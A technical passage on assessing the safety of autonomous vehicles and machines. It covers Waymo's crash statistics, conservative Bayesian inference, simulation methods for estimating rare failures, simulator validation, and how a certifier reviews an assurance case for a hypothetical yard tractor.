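Neither chance nor any known reporting problem can explain the large reductions in injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes for Waymo's cars on city streets in these areas. The position Zipper (2026) took in January in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* is therefore now too sceptical about injuries in this setting. More mileage has also settled some questions about particular groups, such as cyclists. Teoh and colleagues found only three crashes with cyclists, so their ratio of 1.19 had a wide interval, from 0.38 to 3.69. In its longer record, Waymo counts nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 predicted by the human benchmark.

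Waymo's fatality rate is still uncertain, and the company does not publish one separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, estimates that a fleet needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it has at most one per 100 million miles. If involvement counts regardless of fault, Waymo has already had a fatal crash, in San Francisco. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, one such crash raises the required mileage from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

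A comparison with local drivers is similarly sensitive to small changes in the count. Teoh and colleagues' figures imply about 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million human miles, counting each vehicle in a crash separately. At that rate, we would expect about six involvements over Waymo's mileage. The difference would be statistically significant if Waymo had been involved in only one fatal crash, but not if it had been involved in two. This calculation is rough because the roads and years do not match exactly, but it shows that the result can depend on whether one stationary, empty car is counted.

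Local results can also look stronger than they are. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, where it has had none in 8.6 million miles. At the human rate of 0.22 per million miles, drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none.

No other driverless operator publishes enough mileage for a similar comparison, and Waymo's record cannot be used to estimate risk in snow or for another company's software. The evidence also came after deployment, and Waymo uses a safety case, not this record, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. The yard tractor's applicant has no fleet of this size and needs approval before deployment, so it has to find another way to shorten the test.

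### Giving credit for prior confidence

*Bayesian* methods include what the applicant knew before the test, which the failure-free formula leaves out. An assessor expresses this knowledge as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the *prior*, and updates it with the test results. The updated distribution gives the probability that the network meets its target, which the classical calculation could not provide.

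A complete prior is hard to justify, so Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires the assessor to justify less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. If the statement is right, the result cannot be too optimistic, whatever else the assessor believes.

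Suppose the tractor's assessor is 90% confident that the network misses at most one person in 100,000. The least favourable prior places that 0.9 at exactly one in 100,000, the worst rate the statement allows. It places the other 0.1 just above one in 1,000, because a network that barely violates the target is the hardest kind of bad network to expose by testing. After n encounters without a miss, the probability that the network meets the target is:

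0.9 × 0.99999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.99999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 0.95 after about 755 encounters, a quarter of the classical number. The answer depends heavily on the prior (all values are illustrative):

| Prior confidence | That the miss rate is at most | Encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 100,000 | 755 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 2,000 | 1,494 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 | No number is enough |
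| 0.8 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,574 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 2,973 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 5,191 |

In the third row, 90% confidence that the network meets its target does not help, because the least favourable prior puts the good networks exactly at the target and the bad ones just above it, and no test can tell them apart. To benefit from the method, the assessor has to be confident that the network is considerably better than required. An assessor with little confidence needs more testing than the classical formula gives.

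To allow for failures, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* adds a lower limit on the failure rate to the prior. Without this limit, the least favourable prior would put all 0.9 of the prior confidence on a perfect network, and a single miss would eliminate that confidence. With a lower limit of one miss in a million (illustrative), the assessor of the tractor would need about 7,660 encounters after one miss, well above the classical 4,740, so an applicant who claims great confidence and then sees a failure needs more evidence than if they had not made the claim.

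### Where could 0.9 come from?

The assessor's figure of 0.9 means roughly that if the same team built ten such detectors in the same way, nine would miss no more than one person in 100,000. The natural evidence for this would be a record of earlier detectors. But it would take about 300,000 encounters without a failure to show that even one of them was that good, a hundred times as many as in the test the applicant hopes to shorten. A widely used product can accumulate that many encounters over long service, but the first detector in one yard cannot.

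Engineers can sometimes justify strong confidence in a simple component from a proof or from its design. The tractor's conventional braking program might qualify, as might a scanner with years of use in other machines. The network is a poor candidate because its developers aimed for one miss in 1,000 and, in the earlier example, it misses one mechanic in 100, so there is little reason to believe it is a hundred times better than its target. The applicant also cannot use the same recordings both to justify the prior and as the test.

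A certifier should therefore treat 755 as conditional on the assumptions behind it. The certifier can ask the applicant for the whole table, then decide which row the evidence supports. For the tractor's network, the development team's statements of confidence would not persuade the certifier to move far from the classical figure.

Another option is to accept weak evidence at first and limit the exposure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work on "confidence bootstrapping". The operator deploys in stages, and at each stage uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower limit on the probability of getting through the next period without a failure. Safe operation raises that limit and allows a longer or larger next stage. In the yard, the first stage might be one tractor for a month with a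 supervisor walking beside it. Staged approval then follows a numerical rule, though the first stage still depends on the prior.

### Estimating the rate cell by cell

A different approach is to learn more from each recording. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, a group that includes Zhao, combine ordinary test data with tests of local robustness. Their method also uses the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the situations that the system will meet in use. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the error rate λᵢ in each cell i and the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls there, and add up the products:

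λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

The result λ is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input. The earlier calculation for mechanics and other workers was a version with two enormous cells. Dong and colleagues use tiny ones, in four steps:

1. **Divide the inputs.** They make each cell so small that every input in it should have the same correct label. They rely on a finding that, in real image collections, pictures with different labels always differ by at least a certain amount.
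2. **Estimate the profile.** They spread a little probability around each recorded input and add up the contributions, so cells near many recordings get more weight.
3. **Test each cell.** They generate random variations inside the cell and count the errors. If a cell contains recordings with conflicting labels, they count it as wrong throughout.
4. **Combine the results.** They calculate the weighted sum and an upper limit that allows for uncertainty in the estimates.

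They first tried this on an artificial problem whose inputs were pairs of numbers, using 62,500 cells. The plain average error across cells was 0.30%, but the weighted estimate was 0.49%, because inputs were most common near the boundary where the network made its mistakes. But the network's error rate on separate test points was 1.8%. If those points followed the operational profile, their error rate directly estimates the same quantity, so a certifier would want to know why the method's estimate was little more than a quarter as large.

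One possible reason is that Dong and colleagues take the network's own majority answer as correct in cells with no recordings, where nobody has labelled anything. Suppose the yard recordings include no mechanic lying half under a trailer. If the network reports an empty path for every variation of that scene, "empty" counts as correct and the cell gets an error rate of zero. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the network does very badly in some regions, and they suggest paying people to label more inputs.

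### Underwater and on the ground

When the inputs are pictures, there are far too many cells to test. Dong and colleagues studied a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment, where each picture consisted of 196,608 numbers. They trained a second network to compress each picture to eight numbers, estimated the profile from those, and tested a random sample of cells around real pictures. They compared two versions of the object detector, and the one trained on deliberately altered pictures to make it more robust had a lower estimated error rate.

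On a real wheeled robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign, the same training backfired. The robot's score on ordinary test pictures fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the estimates showed that such a loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness. A developer could not have seen this trade-off from ordinary accuracy or a robustness test alone.

The studies establish less for a certifier. They cover only whether the network names an object correctly, although locating the object, reporting it in time and following it from picture to picture also matter for the tractor. For simplicity, the researchers set the cell size without pictures that contained several kinds of object. They could not compare the underwater vehicle with a safety target based on human divers because nobody had collected the divers' accident data. Their calculation for pictures ignores uncertainty in the profile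 and in each cell's error rate because they assumed that most of the uncertainty comes from sampling the cells.

The first step would also be difficult for the tractor. A picture of a worker in dark clothes 20 metres away, with only the head visible above a trailer, may differ from a picture of the empty yard by a few dozen faint pixels. Making the cells small enough to separate the two pictures would leave even more cells to test.

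### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations share a set of assumptions, and an applicant can meet the number of encounters while violating every one of them.

**Encounters may not be independent.** A tractor that passes the same crouching mechanic ten times in an afternoon will probably detect him every time or miss him every time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to such cases, using a model with two unknowns: the overall failure rate and the chance that a failure is directly followed by another. If each miss had a 50% chance of being followed by another under this model, misses would come in clusters, with longer runs of successful detections between them. The classical test would then take about 6,000 encounters instead of 2,995 (illustrative). The applicant can reduce the problem by spreading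 the recordings over many people, days and places, and should report the number of each.

**A miss is counted only if someone notices it.** If the tractor fails to detect a person who then steps aside, the log may show nothing unusual. In the earlier example, the labellers overlooked dark figures that the network also missed, so their labels revealed only two of its seven misses. If a test reveals only two in seven misses, the applicant needs about 10,500 encounters with no observed miss to support the claim. The human crash statistics used for comparison also leave out events that nobody noticed or recorded.

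**The system has to stay the same.** Strictly, the count restarts at zero when the applicant retrains the network or changes the braking program, unless the applicant can argue that the old results still apply. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many software versions. Combining them is reasonable for judging whether the service has reduced injuries so far, but the newest version has driven only some of those miles.

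**The test has to match the operational profile.** This can take a lot of operating time when a limit applies to a particular group. To support a miss rate below one in 500 for mechanics, the applicant needs 1,497 encounters with them. Mechanics account for 5% of encounters, so collecting that many in ordinary operation would take about 300,000 hours. The applicant can pay mechanics to crouch beside trailers and collect the recordings in weeks, but it then has to argue that staged crouching looks like real crouching. Simulated encounters cost even less, but it is harder to argue that they match real ones.

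With separate results for each group, the applicant can update the overall rate without repeating the tests when a group's share of encounters changes. If a new repair bay doubles the mechanics' share, for example, the applicant can recalculate the rate with new weights. This works only for features that the applicant chose to record. If the yard also replaces its lamps, and nobody has measured the miss rate under the new light, the applicant cannot account for that change by adjusting the weights.

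Nobody yet knows how to estimate the operational profile reliably for inputs with as many dimensions as a camera picture. Dong and colleagues list this first among the inherent difficulties. Even if 20 yes-or-no features were enough to describe a yard scene, there would be about a million combinations, and the applicant has 5,000 recorded approaches. Compressing the pictures makes the calculation possible but loses some detail. In the underwater study, compression preserved the main objects and blurred the background, and in a yard picture a mechanic in dark overalls would be part of the background. A solution would have to bound how far the estimated profile could be from the true one and how much that error could raise the miss rate.

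## Finding rare failures in simulation

Some encounters are too rare or too dangerous to record as often as a test requires. For example, nobody can ask a mechanic to lie half under a trailer while a loaded tractor drives at them. Recorded images also stay the same when the tractor brakes, although braking should change what its camera captures. In a simulator, the applicant can repeat such an encounter thousands of times, and each braking command changes the camera images that follow.

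Simulation is mainly used to find failures so that engineers can fix them, and to estimate how often failures will occur in service. These uses are easy to confuse. A search for failures deliberately picks bad situations, so if 500 of its 1,000 runs end in a collision, that proportion does not measure how often the tractor will hit someone. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) adds an intermediate task, finding the most likely failure.

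*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, also warns that a simulator milder than reality hides failures and creates false confidence, while engineers using one that is harsher or wrong waste time on failures that never happen in the real world.

### From a scenario to a test case

In *scenario-based testing*, engineers start with an abstract description, such as "a mechanic crouches beside a trailer in the tractor's path at night". They then choose which parameters to vary and over what ranges, and pick exact values for each run. For the mechanic, the parameters might be the brightness of the lamps, the shade of the overalls, how much of the body the trailer hides, the distance at which the mechanic comes into view, and the tractor's speed. If engineers chose ten values for each of these five parameters, for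 example, they would need 100,000 runs to test every combination.

Two standards for road vehicles cover this work. ISO 34502 describes the overall process, but only for motorways and similar roads (ISO, 2022). ISO 34505 covers how to turn a scenario into a test case (ISO, 2025). It lists what a test case must contain, including its objective, inputs, steps, platform and expected result, and gives frequency, criticality and complexity as example criteria for judging a scenario.

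A large set of scenarios can still test very little. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios in which only four were distinct, while the other 48 differed from those four only in objects that did not affect how the vehicle should drive. A grid of parameters also gives every combination equal weight, although some might occur daily in the yard and others once in ten years.

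### Searching for failures

*Adaptive stress testing* replaces the grid with a program that chooses a disturbance at each moment of the simulation, such as an error in the perceived position of another vehicle. The program loses points for choosing unlikely disturbances and for runs that end without a collision, especially if the vehicles stayed far apart. Over many runs, it learns to cause collisions with disturbances that are as likely as possible.

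In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried this on the planning software of a commercial driverless truck made by Torc Robotics. In a simulator called Object Sim, a car cut in front of the truck while random errors shifted the truck's perception of the car's position. The typical error along the road was 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the car.

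They compared adaptive stress testing with plain random sampling and with a third method, *diffusion-based failure sampling*. This method keeps the 30% of runs that came closest to a collision, trains a generative model on their disturbances, and uses the model to produce new ones. Both search methods trained on 1,000 runs before the final comparison:

| Method | Runs in the comparison | Runs with a collision |
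|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | None |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | About 95% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | About 3% |

Only the first row gives a collision rate under the assumed errors. By the formula for failure-free tests, 2,000 runs without a collision support an upper limit of about one collision in 670 runs, with 95% confidence. The other two rows measure how well each method searches for failures.

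Adaptive stress testing produced many collisions, but they tended to follow a single pattern. The diffusion method found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and resulted from more plausible errors. In four of its nine collisions, the truck could not physically have braked in time. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

The search worked on errors in position, so it did not test a network on pictures. The noise model also scores the error at each moment separately, whereas a network's misses tend to persist from one picture to the next. The tractor's applicant could use the method to test the braking program, for example by searching for position errors that keep placing a worker just outside the tractor's path. Searching for failures of the network would require a simulator that generates pictures.

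### Turning failures into a rate

To estimate a rate by plain sampling, the applicant draws encounters from the operational profile and counts the collisions. If the true probability of a collision is μ, the relative error after N runs is typically:

√((1 − μ) / (μN))

In the tractor's risk calculation, the network misses one person in 1,000 and the scanner fails one time in 100, so one encounter in 100,000 ends in a collision. For a relative error of 10%, the applicant needs:

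N = (1 − 0.00001) / (0.1² × 0.00001) ≈ 10 million

If each run takes 20 seconds, this would keep one computer busy for more than six years (illustrative).

*Importance sampling* reduces the work by drawing from a different distribution, the *proposal*, in which failures are more common. It then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability density of encounter x in operation and q(x) is its density under the proposal, the estimate is:

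μ̂ = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) × F(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

F(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The weight w corrects for how much the proposal changes the probability of each run, so a collision that the proposal makes 10,000 times as likely counts as 1/10,000 of a collision.

Suppose the proposal makes every kind of collision exactly 10,000 times as likely, so that one run in ten fails. The number of runs needed for the same accuracy falls to:

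N = (1 − 0.1) / (0.1² × 0.1) = 900

The computer would finish in five hours. An even better proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to how likely each one is. But building it requires knowing the failures that the applicant is trying to find, as Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) explain in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. Practical methods start with a guess and improve it as failures appear. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) used such a method in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* to evaluate OpenPilot, a commercial driving system, without access to its internal workings.

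A good proposal is hard to build for long encounters, because the weights for successive moments multiply. If the proposal makes the error in each of an approach's 34 pictures 1.5 times as likely as in operation, the weight for the whole approach is 1/1.5³⁴, or about one millionth. A few runs with unusually large weights can then dominate the estimate. Delecki and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing each disturbance according to the current state of the simulation. On four test systems, their method gave more accurate estimates than plain sampling and earlier forms of importance sampling.

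The problem is easier with few parameters. Moss and colleagues studied a network that finds runways in pictures from a landing aircraft. They varied only the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, generated a picture for each pair of values, and recorded whether the network found the runway. They then trained a statistical model to predict where the network would fail, so they could do the importance sampling on this model, which takes less compute than the simulator. In 2023 they were using the method to supplement the FAA certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Two parameters describe a runway approach fairly well if the weather and the runway stay the same, but they would leave out most of what matters in a freight yard.

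### A narrow interval around the wrong number

The correction works only for failures that the proposal can reach. Suppose that two of the ten collisions per million encounters involve workers who step out from behind a trailer, and the other eight involve crouching mechanics. The applicant's search finds only the first kind, so its proposal makes that kind occur in one run in ten but the second in only one run in a million (all figures are illustrative).

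In 900 runs, the applicant would expect about 90 collisions, each with a weight of 0.00002. The estimate would be two collisions per million encounters, with a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 2.4, while the true rate is ten per million. Nothing in the results would show the error, and more runs would at first only narrow the interval.

The formula is still unbiased in this example, because the proposal can produce a crouching mechanic. About one campaign in 1,100 would include such a collision, and its weight of 8 would raise the estimate to nearly one collision per 100 encounters. The average over all possible campaigns is therefore correct, but the applicant runs only one, which will almost certainly give a result five times too low. If the proposal could never produce a crouching mechanic, even the average would be wrong.

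Stricter statistics can expose the problem without solving it. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose guarantee holds for a finite number of samples, and discusses general inequalities that also cover weighted estimates. One of these, Hoeffding's inequality, depends on the largest possible weight. With 900 runs and weights up to 8, the resulting bound places the estimate only within 0.36 of the true probability, which is valid but too wide to be useful for a target of 0.00001.

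Other methods are designed to cover several kinds of failure at once. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines several proposals and reports accurate estimates on numerical examples for probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000. A certifier should still ask for a separate search for each group of people in the assurance case, because a method can combine only the failures it has found.

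### Approaching the failure in steps

*Subset simulation* avoids having to design a proposal by splitting a rare event into a series of more common ones. If D is the smallest distance between the tractor and a person during an encounter, and d₁, d₂ and so on are ever smaller distances, then:

P(collision) = P(D < d₁) × P(D < d₂ | D < d₁) × … × P(collision | D < dₖ)

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the same idea under the name *multilevel splitting*. For the tractor, it might work like this:

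1. Simulate 1,000 ordinary encounters and keep the 100 in which the tractor came closest to a person. The largest distance among these becomes d₁.
2. Make small random changes to those 100 to produce 900 new encounters, accepting only changes that keep the distance below d₁ and preserve the proportions of the operational profile.
3. Keep the closest 100 of these 1,000, and repeat until the encounters end in collisions.

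Each level has a probability of one in ten, so five levels reach one in 100,000. This takes about 4,600 runs. If the runs were independent, the relative error would be about 21%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 21,000 runs. The actual error is larger because each new encounter resembles the one it came from.

Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use similar techniques, but find them hard to apply when scenarios have many parameters. The measure of closeness can also steer the search away from some failures. People who step out from behind trailers cause many near misses, so those encounters would fill the early levels. The network might detect most crouching mechanics in time and fail to detect a few at all, so that encounters with them produce hardly any near misses. The search could then discard every encounter with a mechanic before finding one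 that ends in a collision.

### Comparing the simulator with reality

All these calculations estimate the failure rate in the simulator. To show that this rate also applies in the yard, the applicant has to compare simulated encounters with real ones. *VP-AutoTest* (2025), for example, uses five measures to compare results from a combined physical and virtual test platform with data from real vehicles, and reports close agreement.

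The comparison has to cover whatever the safety claim depends on. If the claim concerns braking, the applicant can compare stopping distances, but a claim about the network requires comparing its detections. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that engineers should check that simulated rain affects perception as real rain does, rather than rely on its nominal intensity alone.

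Small errors matter when the target is strict. The chance of a real miss cannot be greater than the sum of two probabilities:

P(real miss) ≤ P(simulated miss) + P(real miss but simulated detection)

The applicant can estimate the probability of a real miss that the simulator fails to show by staging encounters on a track and reproducing each in the simulator. If 300 pairs contain no such miss, the probability is below 1% with 95% confidence. That limit is still ten times the total miss rate the network is allowed, which is one in 1,000. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 2,995 pairs with no such miss, as many real encounters as testing the network directly. The simulator therefore saves physical testing only if its agreement with the track results also holds for encounters that nobody has staged.

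### What regulators and ISO require

The new UN regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. Governments can object to it until the end of January 2027, according to a United Nations notice (2026). A parallel global rule has similar requirements. London explains in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft of this rule required manufacturers to document each simulation's limits, assumptions and numerical error estimates, and to explain any differences from real tests. The draft set no threshold for accuracy. London works for a simulation company, which benefits from such rules.

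ISO has now published a standard for judging the simulator itself, ISO/PAS 34506:2026. It came out on 7 October and its developers announced it in November. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes qualification at three levels:

- **Performance:** how well the simulation environment performs.
- **Process:** how its makers developed it.
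- **Usage:** how the applicant uses it.

The standard can support an application under the UN regulation but does not replace the regulation's requirements. According to Highways News, the standard's principles can apply outside road transport, which would make it useful for the tractor.

According to ISO (2026), the standard covers both replayed inputs and simulations in which the system's actions affect what happens next, but not the validation of individual models, such as sensor models. The tractor's applicant still has to find a way to validate the simulated camera, on which all the evidence about the network depends. Some test schemes leave out perception altogether. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, allows idealised perception in some virtual tests. A car could pass such a test even if its real cameras often missed people.

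### Generated pictures and learned worlds

Developers increasingly use neural networks to make simulated images look real. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether perception models respond to such images for the same reasons as to real ones. It compares real street scenes with versions from ten image generators, using three models that estimate steering angle, drivable area and lane lines.

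For each picture, they searched for a small change that would shift the model's output by a set amount, then mapped where the change fell. A model might give the same steering angle for both pictures but rely on the lane markings in one and on the sky in the other. The similarity of the pictures or outputs was at best a weak and inconsistent predictor of the similarity of the maps. In a case constructed to contain a known difference of this kind, the difference appeared in the maps but not in the outputs. However, using the maps to improve the generators brought no advantage. The maps are also a form of explanation, so an applicant would have to test their faithfulness.

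A *world model* goes further and generates the whole simulation. It is a neural network, trained on recordings, that predicts what the camera will see after each action. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, propose five levels that such a model should pass before its results count as safety evidence:

| Level | What the developer must show |
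|---|---|
| L0 | The generated video looks realistic and stays coherent |
| L1 | The world responds differently to different actions |
| L2 | The responses are valid within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the model refuses other inputs |
| L3 | Engineers can tell whether a failure came from the world model or the system under test |
| L4 | Results in the world model predict results in reality |

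When two driving models, Vista and Epona, were compared on the lower levels, the one with the more realistic video was worse at following the commanded actions. Realistic video is therefore poor evidence that a braking test will have the right outcome.

In the tractor example, human drivers slow down early, so recordings of their driving contain almost no full-speed approaches towards a mechanic. A world model trained on these recordings would have to extrapolate to simulate such an approach. It might simulate the mechanic stepping aside, because people in the recordings usually had time to do so.

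### Situations nobody has recorded

The applicant can measure the difference between simulated and real perception errors only where it has real data. Oefinger and colleagues call the difference immeasurable for world models that generate futures with no matching recording. Lambertenghi and colleagues leave open the broader question of how evidence can extend beyond the conditions in which engineers compared simulation with reality. No accepted method puts an upper limit on the difference in perception errors for situations that nobody has recorded. Such a method would have to show how quickly the difference can grow as a scene departs from the recorded ones, and which features of the scene make it grow.

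Until then, a certifier can accept a simulated failure rate as supporting evidence where simulation has been compared with reality for the same kinds of people, posture and light. Elsewhere, simulation is more useful for choosing physical tests. If the network misses a mechanic half under a trailer in simulation, the team can build the scene with a dummy and drive the tractor at it. This would show whether the failure occurs only in simulation. It would not reveal real failures that the simulation missed, because a team has little reason to build a scene in which the simulated tractor stopped safely.

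## Reviewing the case and deciding on approval

The applicant now gives the notified body its assurance case for the tractor, along with the supporting test reports, heatmaps and simulation results. The applicant's team has spent months arguing that the tractor is safe, so it will find it hard to notice what it has overlooked. The certifier should look for reasons to refuse approval and check whether the case adequately addresses them.

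### The order of work

The certifier first checks the scope of the case, which has to describe the machine that will run in the yard, with the same camera, braking program and frozen network. A *hash*, a short code calculated from the file of weights, almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single digit, so the certifier can compare hashes to confirm that the testers used the installed network. The certifier also compares the ODD with the yard, preferably by visiting during a night shift. If lorries queue across the tractor's lane every Friday and the ODD does not mention them, the case does not cover the yard's actual conditions.

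Next, the certifier traces each claim down to its evidence and then works in the other direction, from the raw recordings up. Suppose the applicant left 1% of its recorded approaches out of the tests because someone judged the pictures unusable. If the certifier picks 300 approaches at random from the camera's original logs, the chance of finding at least one of those left out is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

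Reviewers would not find the omission by sampling the finished test set. Lee and colleagues also want reviewers to check that the evidence is authentic, complete and consistent.

The certifier cannot repeat 5,000 approaches, so it repeats or witnesses the tests that the argument depends on most. It should choose the details of these tests, such as a dummy in dark overalls crouching between two lamps, after the applicant has frozen the network. Twenty successful runs would prove little, but two or three misses would cast serious doubt on the applicant's report.

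After searching for defeaters, the certifier records its conditions and decides. In the earlier example, the network misses one mechanic in 100, while the limit for any listed group is one in 500. The certifier could refuse approval, ask for a better network, or require that mechanics stay out of the tractor's lanes. A sign that kept 90% of mechanics out would lower the average risk, but the network would still miss one in 100 of those who entered (all figures are illustrative). A gate that cuts the tractor's power when someone opens it would work better, because it doesn't rely on anyone remembering a rule. The certifier should also record which doubts it accepted and why.

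### Access and independence

A certifier that sees only reports depends on what the applicant chose to write. To do the work above, it needs the raw recordings and their labels, the log of every run on the test set, and the tool that replays recordings through the network and the braking program. It also needs to be able to run the frozen network on its own pictures. It can do all this on a computer at the applicant's office, so the applicant does not have to hand over the weights.

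The applicant pays for the review, which creates a conflict of interest that EU product law tries to limit. A notified body may not design, make or sell the products it assesses, and its assessors' pay may not depend on how many assessments they complete or on the results. But applicants can usually choose between notified bodies, and a body that often refuses approval may lose customers. The certifier therefore has to decide for itself how long the review takes and which tests to witness. An applicant may reasonably question a bill, but should not be able to shorten the review by doing so.

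### What can be wrong with a case

The certifier looks for defeaters that the applicant's own search missed. The remedy for each depends on whether the flaw is in the evidence, an inference or the claim itself.

**The evidence is wrong.** The certifier relabels some test pictures and finds workers the original labellers missed. The applicant then has to correct the labels and recalculate the miss rate.

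**An inference fails.** The applicant made most of its recordings in its own test yard, where the lamps stand 10 metres apart. In the customer's yard they are 25 metres apart (illustrative), with dark gaps between them. More recordings from the test yard would not show how the tractor performs in those gaps, so the applicant has to record in the customer's yard or restrict the tractor to daylight.

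**Evidence contradicts the claim.** A single miss disproves a claim that the tractor stops for everyone, but a claimed miss rate is harder to disprove. Suppose the applicant claims a rate of one in 1,000, and the network misses three people in its first 500 encounters. If the claim were true, a result at least that bad would occur only about 1.4% of the time. The misses could still be bad luck, but the certifier should suspend its review until the applicant explains them.

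### Catalogues and cards

Reviewers usually rely on experience and imagination to search for defeaters. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, tried to give the search more structure. They looked for safety arguments published from 2004 to 2024 that included defeaters and added some of their own about small drones, which gave them six arguments from ten papers. Two researchers independently sorted the defeaters, and the team agreed on seven broad categories.

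One category contains 18 logical fallacies, most of them from a 2006 taxonomy by William Greenwell and colleagues. An example is the circular argument, which uses its conclusion as a premise. Another category covers changes in context, such as operator mistakes, wrong settings and unexpected weather. A third covers weak evidence, including training data that leave out local conditions and tests that omit difficult cases.

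A reviewer can use the taxonomy as a checklist, but completing it does not show that the reviewer has found every problem. Six arguments are a small sample, the categories overlap, and the researchers warn that relying on past cases may lead reviewers to overlook new kinds of problem.

The same group then studied how engineers record defeaters. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for good documentation. Their card has fields for what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when and where it applies, and how the team will deal with it. They filled in cards for a drone and for a system of molecules designed to compute, and published twelve more for seven other systems.

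The drone's card concerns a claim that the drone reliably detects nearby aircraft. Its engineers had assumed that combining several sensors provides redundancy, but combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their shared errors. The proposed remedy keeps the camera from pointing too near the sun, but it is not available on every model. The tractor's certifier could similarly ask whether the camera and the scanner fail independently, as assumed.

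Reviewers still need to read a completed card critically. One field of the drone's card lists delayed manoeuvres in two of eight test flights, and another lists the defeater as appearing in 15% of 100 missions, with no explanation of how the two sets of flights relate. Gohar and colleagues also warn of *defeater hacking*, in which a team records many trivial defeaters and leaves out the serious ones. They have not yet run a user study, so it is unknown whether the cards help reviewers find more flaws.

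### Putting a number on confidence

Certifiers have to make one decision from dozens of doubts of different sizes, and some researchers want to calculate an overall confidence. One common tool is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of uncertain statements with probabilities that describe how each depends on others. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the tractor's test labels are correct. If they are, the assessor is 95% confident that the detector meets its target, and if not, only 50% confident:

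0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.91

If a check of the labels reduces the 90% to 60%, the overall confidence falls to 77%.

*Dempster–Shafer* methods keep ignorance separate from disbelief. An assessor might assign 0.6 to "this report supports the claim" and leave 0.4 uncommitted, with nothing assigned to "the claim is false". Combining two such reports by the standard rule gives a belief of:

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

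This is reasonable if the reports are independent. If both laboratories used the same mislabelled recordings, the second report adds little evidence, and the belief should stay near 0.6. All values are illustrative.

In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve proposed methods, most of them based on one of these two approaches. By altering the inventors' published examples, they showed that every method could give implausible results. They also found little evidence that the methods would work reliably in practice, since inventors usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment. Suppose a method averages confidence over ten hazards. If nine score 0.99 and the tenth, which could kill someone, scores 0 because nobody has dealt with it, the average is still 0.89.

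Defenders reply that reviewers judge confidence anyway, and that writing the numbers down lets others challenge them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the criticism of existing methods but think numbers can be useful in a more limited role. Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers first have to establish that the argument is logically sound, which should exclude a case with an untreated hazard. They can then add up the remaining doubts. In a deductive step, the doubt about the upper claim cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about the claims below it. If the tractor's five sub-claims and one side claim each have a doubt of 1%, the doubt about the upper claim is at most 6%.

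This limit holds even if the doubts are related, but it becomes useless in a large case. With 100 claims that each carry 1% doubt, the limit is 100%. The 1% is also somebody's opinion, and an applicant who needs a better total can lower it. A certifier can use such numbers to decide which claims to examine first, but the evidence does not justify using a case's score above 95% as the reason to approve a machine.

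### The Nimrod safety case

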